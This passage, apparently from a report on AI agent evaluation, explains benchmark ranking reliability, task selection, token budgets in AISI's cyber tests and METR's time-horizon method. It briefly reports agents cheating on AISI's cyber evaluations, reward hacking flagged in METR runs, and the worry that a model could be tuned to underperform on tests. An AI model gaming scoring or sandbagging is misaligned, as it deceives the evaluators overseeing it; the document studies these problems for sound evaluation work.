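The real data show the same contrast. Across the nine main benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking agents and 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Five of the nine show the range:

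| Benchmark | Tasks | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Online Mind2Web has more than six times as many tasks as CORE-Bench Hard but is much worse for ranking models. Its two scaffolds, BrowserUse and SeeAct, suited different developers' models, and more website tasks would not change that. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by no more than 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks.

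CORE-Bench Hard has the highest reliability, 0.841, even though the two Opus models swapped ranks on it. Its models differ more in accuracy than those on any other benchmark in the set, so changing the scaffold doesn't reverse the order of most pairs. About one random pair in eight would still be in the wrong order, mostly models with similar accuracy, such as two versions of Opus. Claude Code also has little weight in the estimate, because Carlini ran only four models with it and the data include 56 combinations of model and scaffold.

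A reliability figure therefore depends on both the benchmark and the models being compared. If the models in the worked example were half as far apart, the model variance would fall from 1 to 0.25, and R would fall from 0.48 to 0.19 on the same 50 tasks. People who compare only the newest models from the leading developers are in roughly this position.

The figures for models are rough, and the contrast between agents and models is much better supported than any single figure. None of the nine benchmarks has more than three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree. Their estimate for Online Mind2Web is 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has 13 models but only 14 combinations of model and scaffold,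 so its figure of 0.375 rests on almost no evidence about scaffolds.

From the pooled data, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they suit. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score but solve different tasks. This makes models harder to rank, but someone looking for the capability ceiling can run both scaffolds and count a task as within reach if either one succeeds.

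A score can be unreliable even when the ranking is sound. When a safety team compares a score with a threshold of 70%, easy tasks or a poor scaffold can change the result even if they affect every model equally. The task, scaffold and scaffold–task variances therefore also count as error. If each of them is 1, the reliability of 0.48 in the worked example drops to 0.32. In the leaderboard's real data, Hardy and colleagues find that the reliability of absolute scores stays near zero on several benchmarks however many tasks they add, and they don't recommend using the scores this way.

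### Why pooling benchmarks helps

Many readers use a leaderboard to learn which model is better at agent work in general. Each benchmark is then one sample of that work, and a model may happen to suit it. The formula must then include the model–benchmark interaction variance, divided by the number of benchmarks b, and the model–scaffold–benchmark interaction variance, divided by b × s.

Squaring the standard deviations that Hardy and colleagues report gives variances of about 0.61 for models, 0.27 for model–benchmark, 0.13 for model–scaffold and 0.30 for the three-way match. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, R is 0.61/1.31, or 0.47. With nine benchmarks, the 0.27 and the 0.30 each fall to about 0.03, and R rises to 0.76. The published projections are slightly lower because they allow for a limited number of tasks. They give 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with the same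 number of tasks spread over nine.

Spreading the tasks out also saves money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs over $47,000, while running 14 tasks from each would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71. However, using fewer tasks makes the ranking less precise. When Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random, 500 times over, the order of the models had an average correlation of 0.93 with the order on the full set, but the top model differed in 17% of the draws, and models moved by four places on average.

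CORE-Bench Hard contributed more to the pooled ranking than any other benchmark. Because Opus 4.5 has solved it, it will do little to distinguish later models from one another.

### Keeping the order with fewer tasks

Hardy and colleagues advise spreading effort over more benchmarks and scaffolds. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) addresses the same costs by looking for a smaller set of tasks that ranks agents in the same order as the full benchmark. The data come from seven of the nine Holistic Agent Leaderboard benchmarks and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which adds 101 agents with 23 scaffolds.

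Ndzomga chose tasks using the results of some agents, then checked whether scores on those tasks ranked other agents in the same order as the full benchmark. In one of five versions of this check, Ndzomga left out every agent with a particular scaffold when choosing the tasks. The rank correlation with the full benchmark ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 across the five versions, where 1 would mean an identical order.

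Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation in scores when one agent was left out, but 65% when a whole scaffold was left out and 54% when a random fifth of the agents were left out. On Online Mind2Web, predictions for a new scaffold were worse than giving every agent the average score, though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga offers a plausible explanation. If a new scaffold adds ten points to every agent's score, every prediction is ten points too low, but the order is still right.

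These correlations are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever method of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, the rank correlations were 0.85 to 0.91.

The method that did best overall is a simple rule that keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. This works because a task helps to order two agents only if one passes and the other fails. If each agent has a chance p of passing, that happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5, 42% when p is 0.3, and 4% when p is 0.02.

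Ndzomga takes the same expression from item response theory, a branch of test statistics that gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty d. The chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

A small increase in ability raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). The result of a single attempt, counted as 1 or 0, has a variance that is also p(1 − p). The information that an attempt gives about ability is the squared rate divided by the variance:

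[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to half the peak at about 15% and 85%. At 30% and 70% it is still 84% of the peak. The theory would allow the 15–85% band, but Ndzomga chose 30–70% to cut about half of the tasks.

On seven of the benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the rank correlation at about 0.95. CORE-Bench Hard shrank from 45 tasks to 15. The rule failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks fell within the band. Keeping the hardest tasks instead was the worst method, with an average rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.91 for the middle band.

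### What the rule throws away

Tasks that almost no agent solves barely help rank past agents, but they are the most informative about the upper limit of what agents can do. If a new agent solves a task that only 2% of earlier attempts passed, the evaluator learns that agents can now do something they could hardly ever do before. An agent that solves all 15 remaining tasks of CORE-Bench Hard might be able to solve half of the full benchmark or nearly all of it.

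The rule goes wrong because p in the information formula is the tested agent's chance of passing a task, while the rule uses an average over earlier agents. If earlier agents passed one task 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, an agent whose log-odds are higher by 3 on both passes the easier task about 95% of the time and the harder one about 51% of the time. The harder task gives more than five times as much information about this agent as the easier one, but the rule has removed it.

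For the same reason, the selected tasks become less useful for ranking as agents improve. Ndzomga advises running the full benchmark from time to time and after any large jump in ability, and says the shortened version is unsuitable for claims about absolute capability. Some of the tasks that no agent solves are broken, and removing those improves a leaderboard. But an evaluator who wants to know the limit of what agents can do has to inspect each unsolved task to see whether it is broken.

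Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, rank models without giving them any agent tasks. They select 100 questions from 19 benchmarks that need no scaffold, and use the answers to predict which of two models will score higher on an agent benchmark. Across 14 models and four agent benchmarks, the prediction is right 84% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of the real tests. All the scores the method predicts come from one shared scaffold, so the problem that Hardy and colleagues describe applies here too. The method also depends on new models resembling the old ones.

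A set of questions can rank models well without measuring the ability being ranked. SWE-bench Verified, one of the four benchmarks, consists of real bugs in software projects, described in text. Yet 65 of the 100 questions that Song and colleagues selected for it involve understanding images, because visual puzzles happened to separate the models well. A model that solves these puzzles is likely to rank high without having been tested on fixing a bug.

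### Why the two findings agree

According to Ndzomga, the order of agents survives a change of scaffold. According to Hardy and colleagues, a change of scaffold can upset the order of models. Both can be true, as the earlier toy example shows. Models X and Y, each with scaffolds A, B and C, make six agents:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Y with C | 80% |
| X with B | 60% |
| Y with B | 55% |
| X with A | 50% |
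| Y with A | 45% |
| X with C | 40% |

A smaller set of tasks that reproduced this order exactly would have a rank correlation of 1, but it still wouldn't show which model is better, because X leads with A and B while Y leads with C.

Ndzomga's scaffold checks test whether tasks chosen from the results of agents with scaffolds A and B also rank agents with scaffold C correctly. The tasks can pass this test even if models change rank from one scaffold to another. The correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 should therefore be compared with Hardy and colleagues' figures for agents, which are similarly high. On Online Mind2Web, the 30–70% rule had a rank correlation of 0.91 for agents with a new scaffold, and Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.974 for agents but 0.148 for models.

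Ndzomga suggests that a scaffold can rarely lift a weaker model above a much stronger one, though acknowledges that the data don't test this. The conjecture may well be true of models that are far apart. But people usually consult a leaderboard to choose between models near the top, where the differences are small and the low figures for models are a better guide than this conjecture.

### Reporting the best of many variants

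A developer often ends training with several variants of a model, and can test them all and publish the best result. This is a sensible way to look for the upper limit of what an agent can do, but it distorts a ranking, because the best of many results tends to be higher than a single result and developers don't all test the same number of variants.

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard of chat models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented that developers could test variants there privately and publish the score of only one. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

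Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is noise. This is correct, but noise is enough to make the higher score misleading. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the higher score from two identical copies will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest from ten will be about 17.

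Arena estimates this bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and notes that it disappears as new votes come in. Arena also announced that when a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. New votes have the same effect as rerunning the winning scaffold in an agent test and reporting only the new runs.

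Variants can also differ in quality, and new votes don't remove that difference. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena distinguishes this difference from luck and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a good argument for a developer who wants to know how well its models can perform, but it doesn't make the ranking a fair comparison of developers.

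Suppose developer P's variants have true scores that average 1200 with a standard deviation of 20, and developer Q's average 1210 with the same spread. Q submits one variant and can expect a score of 1210. P tests 27 and publishes the best, which will have a true score of about 1240. P's released model is better than Q's, and new votes will confirm its score. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that P is better at building models. P's lead comes from testing more variants, and Q could have reached about 1250 by testing 27.

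Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena says any developer may test as many as its systems can handle. Even with equal access, the scores would not be comparable unless developers tested similar numbers of variants. Publishing that number next to each score would at least let readers see how much a developer had searched for a high-scoring variant.

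### Estimating ability after scores saturate

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so high that it no longer measures or separates them. In the information formula, p is close to 1, so p(1 − p) is close to 0. The usual response is to build a harder benchmark, which is slow and expensive. In October, researchers from LASR Labs, an AI safety research program, and several other institutions tested an alternative in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which uses transcripts as well as scores. When two models both solve a task, one may do so directly and the other after several false starts, and only the transcripts show the difference.

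The researchers simulated saturation with old results by picking out the tasks that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved. For each model released in the next half-year, they used only its successful transcripts on these easy tasks to predict its ability on the harder ones. In the most successful method, a language model compared two transcripts at a time and judged which showed more ability. The researchers converted these judgments into an ability estimate using older models of known ability.

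Comparing pairs of transcripts estimated the abilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 with an average squared error of 0.26. Without the transcripts, all the new models look the same on the easy tasks, so the best available guess for each is the average ability of the older models. That guess had an error of 1.37, about five times as large. Three other methods, such as having a judge score each transcript on its own, were not reliably better than the guess. The improvement from comparing pairs was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, where models work as agents, but not in science or mathematics.

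Limited access to transcripts may restrict the method, since many developers hide their models' reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised the error on coding tasks from 0.18 to 0.62. Even so, the comparisons beat the guess for all six closed models tested on coding tasks, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The worst failure came in early 2025, with the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In mathematics, the judge underestimated all five of these models, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar style explains only part of the error.

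These estimates are promising for ranking models that tie at the top of an old benchmark, at least for agent tasks. They are a weaker basis for judging the hardest tasks a model can do. Solving a hard task shows that a model can do it, but an estimate from easy tasks may be too high or too low. In early 2025, such estimates were far too low for the models whose mathematical ability had just jumped.

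## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

The comparisons of models and scaffolds above mostly did not vary the token budget b in S(m, s, b, T). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, spent much of 2026 measuring how scores change when b rises to tens of millions of tokens. It also publishes a series of results under a deliberately small budget, so it does both kinds of evaluation.

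### How a budget ends a run

AISI's testing software, Inspect, counts the tokens in a run and checks the total each time the scaffold calls the model. Once the total passes the limit, Inspect stops the run and scores whatever the agent has produced. According to *Setting Limits*, a page of the Inspect manual, these runs nearly always score as incorrect. An agent that was one command away from the answer gets the same zero as one that was making no progress.

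By default, the limit covers the text the model reads as well as the text it writes. Because the record of the run goes back to the model at every step, the model reads the early steps many times. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Step n then costs about 1,000 × n tokens, and the first N steps together cost

1,000 × N(N + 1)/2.

A budget of 2.5 million tokens pays for about 70 steps, and doubling it adds only about 30 more.

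Long runs are also limited by how much text a model can take in at once (200,000 tokens for some of the models AISI tested). AISI's larger experiments therefore use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces earlier parts of the record. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compaction starts when the record passes 130,000 tokens. With that rule and very short summaries, 50 million tokens would allow about 770 steps in the example.

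Some evaluators count only output tokens, which gives an agent far more steps within the same token budget. A "one-million-token budget" can therefore allow very different amounts of work in two evaluations.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off attempts at long tasks before it affects short ones. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared token use with human working time on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever agent produced it. The number of tokens in that run was roughly proportional to the time a skilled person needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0.

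AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These grow faster than the exponent implies. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, an exponent of 1 gives 300,000 for an hour and 12 million for a 40-hour week. The evidence that longer tasks need more tokens is stronger than the evidence for how many more, and individual results vary widely around the trend.

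Suppose one agent needs 20,000 tokens for each minute of human work, and another needs 5,000. A cap of 2.5 million tokens stops the first agent on every task longer than about two hours, even if it could finish a ten-hour task with a larger budget. The second agent can complete tasks of up to about eight hours. A capped test therefore partly measures how efficiently an agent uses tokens.

An agent can also spend extra tokens on more planning, checking and fresh starts on a task of the same length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this reason for rising costs from the other, which is that larger tasks take more tokens. A large task may be expensive to run and still cost much less than a human's wages, but an agent that needs ever more tokens for the same task eventually costs too much to be useful.

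The clearest case of a token cap hiding an ability is The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network on which an agent has to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that, with up to 100 million tokens, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, every model would have failed every time. In the earlier formula for how much a failure counts, e would then be zero, so a failure would leave the probability of the ability at its initial 50%.

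### Cyber tasks with 50 million tokens

AISI's first results on large budgets came in March 2026 from joint work with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one call to the model. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, while older models gained less.

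About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The 8% is out of all the selected tasks, including the easy ones. The share is presumably higher among hard tasks, but AISI doesn't report it.

Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

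Steady gains per doubling are therefore compatible with the skeptical view in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that each additional token improves performance less than the one before. MIRI also argues that performance eventually stops rising, but whether it does seems to depend on the task. AISI acknowledges that its March results cover only cyber tasks, that the samples are too small to give precise success rates, and that METR's results suggest smaller gains on some software tasks.

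### The same test on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, extended the work to other subjects in June. They ran three generations of Anthropic's Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, using a single ReAct scaffold. They also reused AISI's results on 71 cyber tasks and The Last Ones. Those results cover a partly different set of models.

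Each model ran ten times on every task in the five main benchmarks. In five of those runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right. In the other five, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the six models and both kinds of run. HealthBench gives partial credit, so its gain is in points on a 100-point scale.

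| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

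Only the FrontierMath row compares budgets that differ by a factor of ten, and it uses just 12 problems, so one problem is worth 8.3 points. The spread between models was 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the average gains.

AISI's July post gives much larger numbers for the same project. It reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on "maths and academic tasks", although the largest budget for Humanity's Last Exam was 5 million. The post doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

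Unless AISI was describing only some of the models, the 22% must be a relative increase, not a gain in percentage points. From 64,000 to 5 million tokens, the average score rose 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 points on FrontierMath. The gains from 1 million tokens upward can't be larger than these, because a task stays solved once the agent has solved it, so scores never fall as the budget grows. A relative increase also fits FrontierMath, where the average score rose from about 51% to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%.

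The 25% gain for software is probably relative too, which would make it about 13 points. The gains of 0.3 and 1.3 in the table are smaller because they start from the top of the usual range of budgets. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens would miss about 13 points on these benchmarks, but one who already allows the largest of the usual budgets would miss very little.

Many of the curves went flat before the largest budget, but this doesn't always mean that the models had reached their limit, because the software ended a run when a model submitted the same answer three times in a row. Among runs without feedback, 94% of those on FrontierMath and 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam ended this way, with tokens left. A scaffold that pushed the models toward new approaches might have produced better results with the same budget. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback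 used all 10 million tokens, and all six models were still improving at that budget.

Newer models outperformed older ones mostly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two runs. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the cyber tasks, but by only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reductions in token use were less consistent. A small token budget can therefore make a new model's lead over its predecessor look smaller than it is.

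### Time horizons under a cap of 2.5 million tokens

AISI keeps a small token budget for tracking progress on cyber tasks over time. It summarizes each model's performance as a time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model is predicted to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert one hour. (METR's better-known horizons usually use 50%.) AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

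The token cap keeps conditions equal for models from different years and limits the cost of testing. It also makes the tasks harder, which delays the point at which the newest models solve nearly all of them. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of the six. AISI wrote in May that horizons would be "impossible to calculate" without the cap.

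The drawback is that the horizons greatly underestimate what the models can do. According to AISI's July post, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of one recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar effect on Lyptus Research's own cyber tasks, where the 50% horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

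A larger budget also makes measured progress faster, because newer models gain more from it. If it multiplied every model's horizon by seven, the doubling time would stay the same. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper, meaning about 60% more doublings in the same period. The doubling time falls by less than 60%, from 67–91 days to 40–50 days, according to The Decoder's report on the July post.

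These estimates for 50 million tokens are uncertain. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours lies outside the range of the data. In May, AISI said such horizons were impossible to calculate. In July, it calculated this one using a statistical method that still gives a finite answer when a model solves almost every task, but that answer depends partly on the method's assumptions. There is strong evidence that larger budgets lengthen horizons, but the 60% figure could change considerably if a few harder tasks were added.

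The token cap may have little effect on how models rank. In July, AISI used the cap when comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. On 70 cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI then repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and the full set of 96 tasks, and found the same matches.

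### When success curves cross

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the token budget. Suppose model V solves 40% of a benchmark with 1 million tokens and gains 3 percentage points each time the budget doubles, while model W starts at 28% and gains 6 points. After d doublings, V is at 40 + 3d and W is at 28 + 6d, so they tie when d = 4, at 16 million tokens, and W leads at larger budgets.

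| Token budget | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 28% |
| 4 million | 46% | 40% |
| 16 million | 52% | 52% |
| 64 million | 58% | 64% |

With AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, V would lead W by 44% to 36%, but with a cap of 50 million, W would lead by 62% to 57%. Both comparisons give the models equal conditions, so the right cap depends on the purpose of the comparison. V is the better choice for a company that can afford 2 million tokens per task. W matters more to a safety team worried about a well-funded attacker, and W's score could exceed 64%, because it is still rising by 6 points with each doubling of the token budget.

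On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens on average over ten runs to reach step 7 than any other model. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5. A test with a very small token budget could have ranked GLM-5.2 first, though its early lead was small enough to be due to chance.

The order of tasks by score can also change. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Giving one agent, Kimi K3, 180 minutes instead of 45 raised its score from 0.184 to 0.541 and changed which of three sets of tasks it did best on. The extra time let the agent test its drafts on the other model and adjust them, and thinking harder was no substitute for this testing.

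Equal token budgets don't cost the same for every model either. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Models also differ in how many tokens they use. On the circuit-design benchmark *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A buyer would learn more from curves that plot performance against dollars rather than tokens.

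### Reporting a curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing success as a function of the token budget. One set of long runs is enough to produce the whole curve. If an agent first solves a task after 12 million tokens, the evaluator can count that run as a failure at every budget below 12 million and a success at every budget of 12 million or more. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit, which may not be true if the agent is told its limit and adjusts its work to fit.

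Long runs are expensive. At 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run, and some newer evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts cost $1 each under a small token cap and 2 succeed, for $50 per success. With a larger cap, attempts cost $4 each and 20 succeed, for $20 per success. With a still larger cap, attempts cost $10 each and 25 succeed, for $40 per success. The middle cap has the lowest cost per success but yields 5 fewer successes than the largest. Someone looking for the capability ceiling has to keep raising the cap past the cheapest point until the number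 of successes stops rising.

Evaluators can also run fewer repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a tool in August that stops the repeats once an estimate is precise enough, and requires more data when successes are very rare. In tests, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% with little effect on the scores. Those tests used benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, which consist of questions rather than long agent tasks. AISI says the reduction may be smaller when evaluators plan few repeats, as they usually do when each run is expensive.

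Success rates also depend on how the token budget is divided. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, which removes the unfair advantage that pass@10 usually has over a single try. At the largest budgets, ten short runs raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. For the three most capable models on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, one long run did better.

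A published curve is therefore meaningful only with a description of how the agent could use its tokens. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues checked for their benchmarks, 42 didn't even give a token budget.

### What repeated submissions measure

Ordinary users rarely let a model try a question hundreds of times and tell it whether each answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models got about 24% of the questions right with their first answer and 42% by the end. Repeated answers added 25 percentage points when the software gave feedback but only 9 when it didn't. Much of the improvement therefore came from feedback that a person asking a hard question couldn't give, because they wouldn't know the answer.

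Removing the feedback only partly answers this objection. A run still counts as a success if any one of a dozen answers is right, but a user would have to pick out the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell the most on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They didn't fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro. A small trial suggested that a language model could often pick out the right answer, which would recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

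The objection applies more to the height of the curves than to their shape. Gains from larger budgets followed the same pattern under all three scoring methods. On FrontierMath, the gain was nearly the same with feedback (11.9 points) as without it (11.4). Feedback mattered more on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain was 15.5 points with it and 8.3 without.

Feedback is realistic for work that can be checked along the way, such as programming or a cyberattack. For such work, long runs with feedback are a reasonable way to look for the limit of an agent's ability, provided that someone checks how the agent succeeded. A larger budget gives an agent more time to find a flaw in the scoring, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For a doctor who wants one reliable answer, the curve for the first answer is more relevant, and it can be much lower.

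## METR's time horizon: a measure of ability that is read as a ranking

METR introduced the time horizon, which AISI uses with a small token cap, in March 2025. It was meant to express an agent's ability in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for the same work. It measures ability, but many people use METR's chart of it to see which model is ahead.

The testing procedure goes back to guidelines on elicitation that METR published in 2024. METR wanted a score for what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, because testing a model as released can understate the risk. Someone who steals a model can train it further, and users of a popular model will try prompts that no evaluator thought of. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes such an adjustment harder to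 hide.

### Three kinds of failure

Under the guidelines, the evaluator splits the tasks into a development set and a test set. The evaluator reads the agent's failures on the development tasks, changes the prompt, scaffold or training, and tries again. The score comes from the test tasks, where the evaluator may repair only some failures.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
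|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the task's instructions | Fix it and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to cure such failures on the development tasks |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it after trying to cure it on the development tasks |

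A spurious failure has a fix that works on nearly all tasks, whereas the fix for a trade-off helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, having an agent check its work less will help it finish more long tasks but lead it to make more mistakes on tricky ones.

Telling spurious failures from real ones takes judgment. METR suggested asking whether an attentive person without special expertise could notice and correct the mistake, and whether the agent keeps erring in the same direction. An agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are is failing spuriously, since a little training or a line in the prompt may fix the problem. The weakness is real if the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens it will need.

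These repairs make sense when looking for an agent's capability ceiling, but they can distort a ranking. Suppose two agents each fail 40 of 100 tasks, and ten of each agent's failures are spurious. An evaluator who reads all of one agent's failures and half of the other's might report scores of 70% and 65%. Both scores are valid lower bounds, but they differ only because the evaluator read more of one agent's failures.

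The guidelines also include checks against scores that are too high. If an agent does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluator may have fitted it too closely to the development set, and should also try a less adapted version. Occasional success on very hard tasks may mean that an agent can pass them with a lucky guess.

An agent may also have memorized the answers during training. METR asked for specific evidence of this, such as long word-for-word stretches of a known solution, or a finished program written in one go when a person would have needed to test and debug it. A surprisingly high score isn't enough, since dropping tasks for that reason would hide real ability. When the evidence is good, the evaluator drops the task and recalculates the weights of the others.

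METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct.

### From test runs to a time horizon

METR's main figure is the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed 50% of the time, while AISI uses 80%. People often mistake this time horizon for the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a fraction of that time for a task that takes a person two hours.

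The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do them as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate instead.

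METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how staff test a new model. They first use a small development set to choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Claude Code, Codex or METR's own Triframe, and to fix spurious failures. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total. (A statistical note from METR gives eight as the typical number of attempts.) Language models and keyword searches flag possible reward hacking, and several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. Staff also check whether the token budget was large enough. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

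METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

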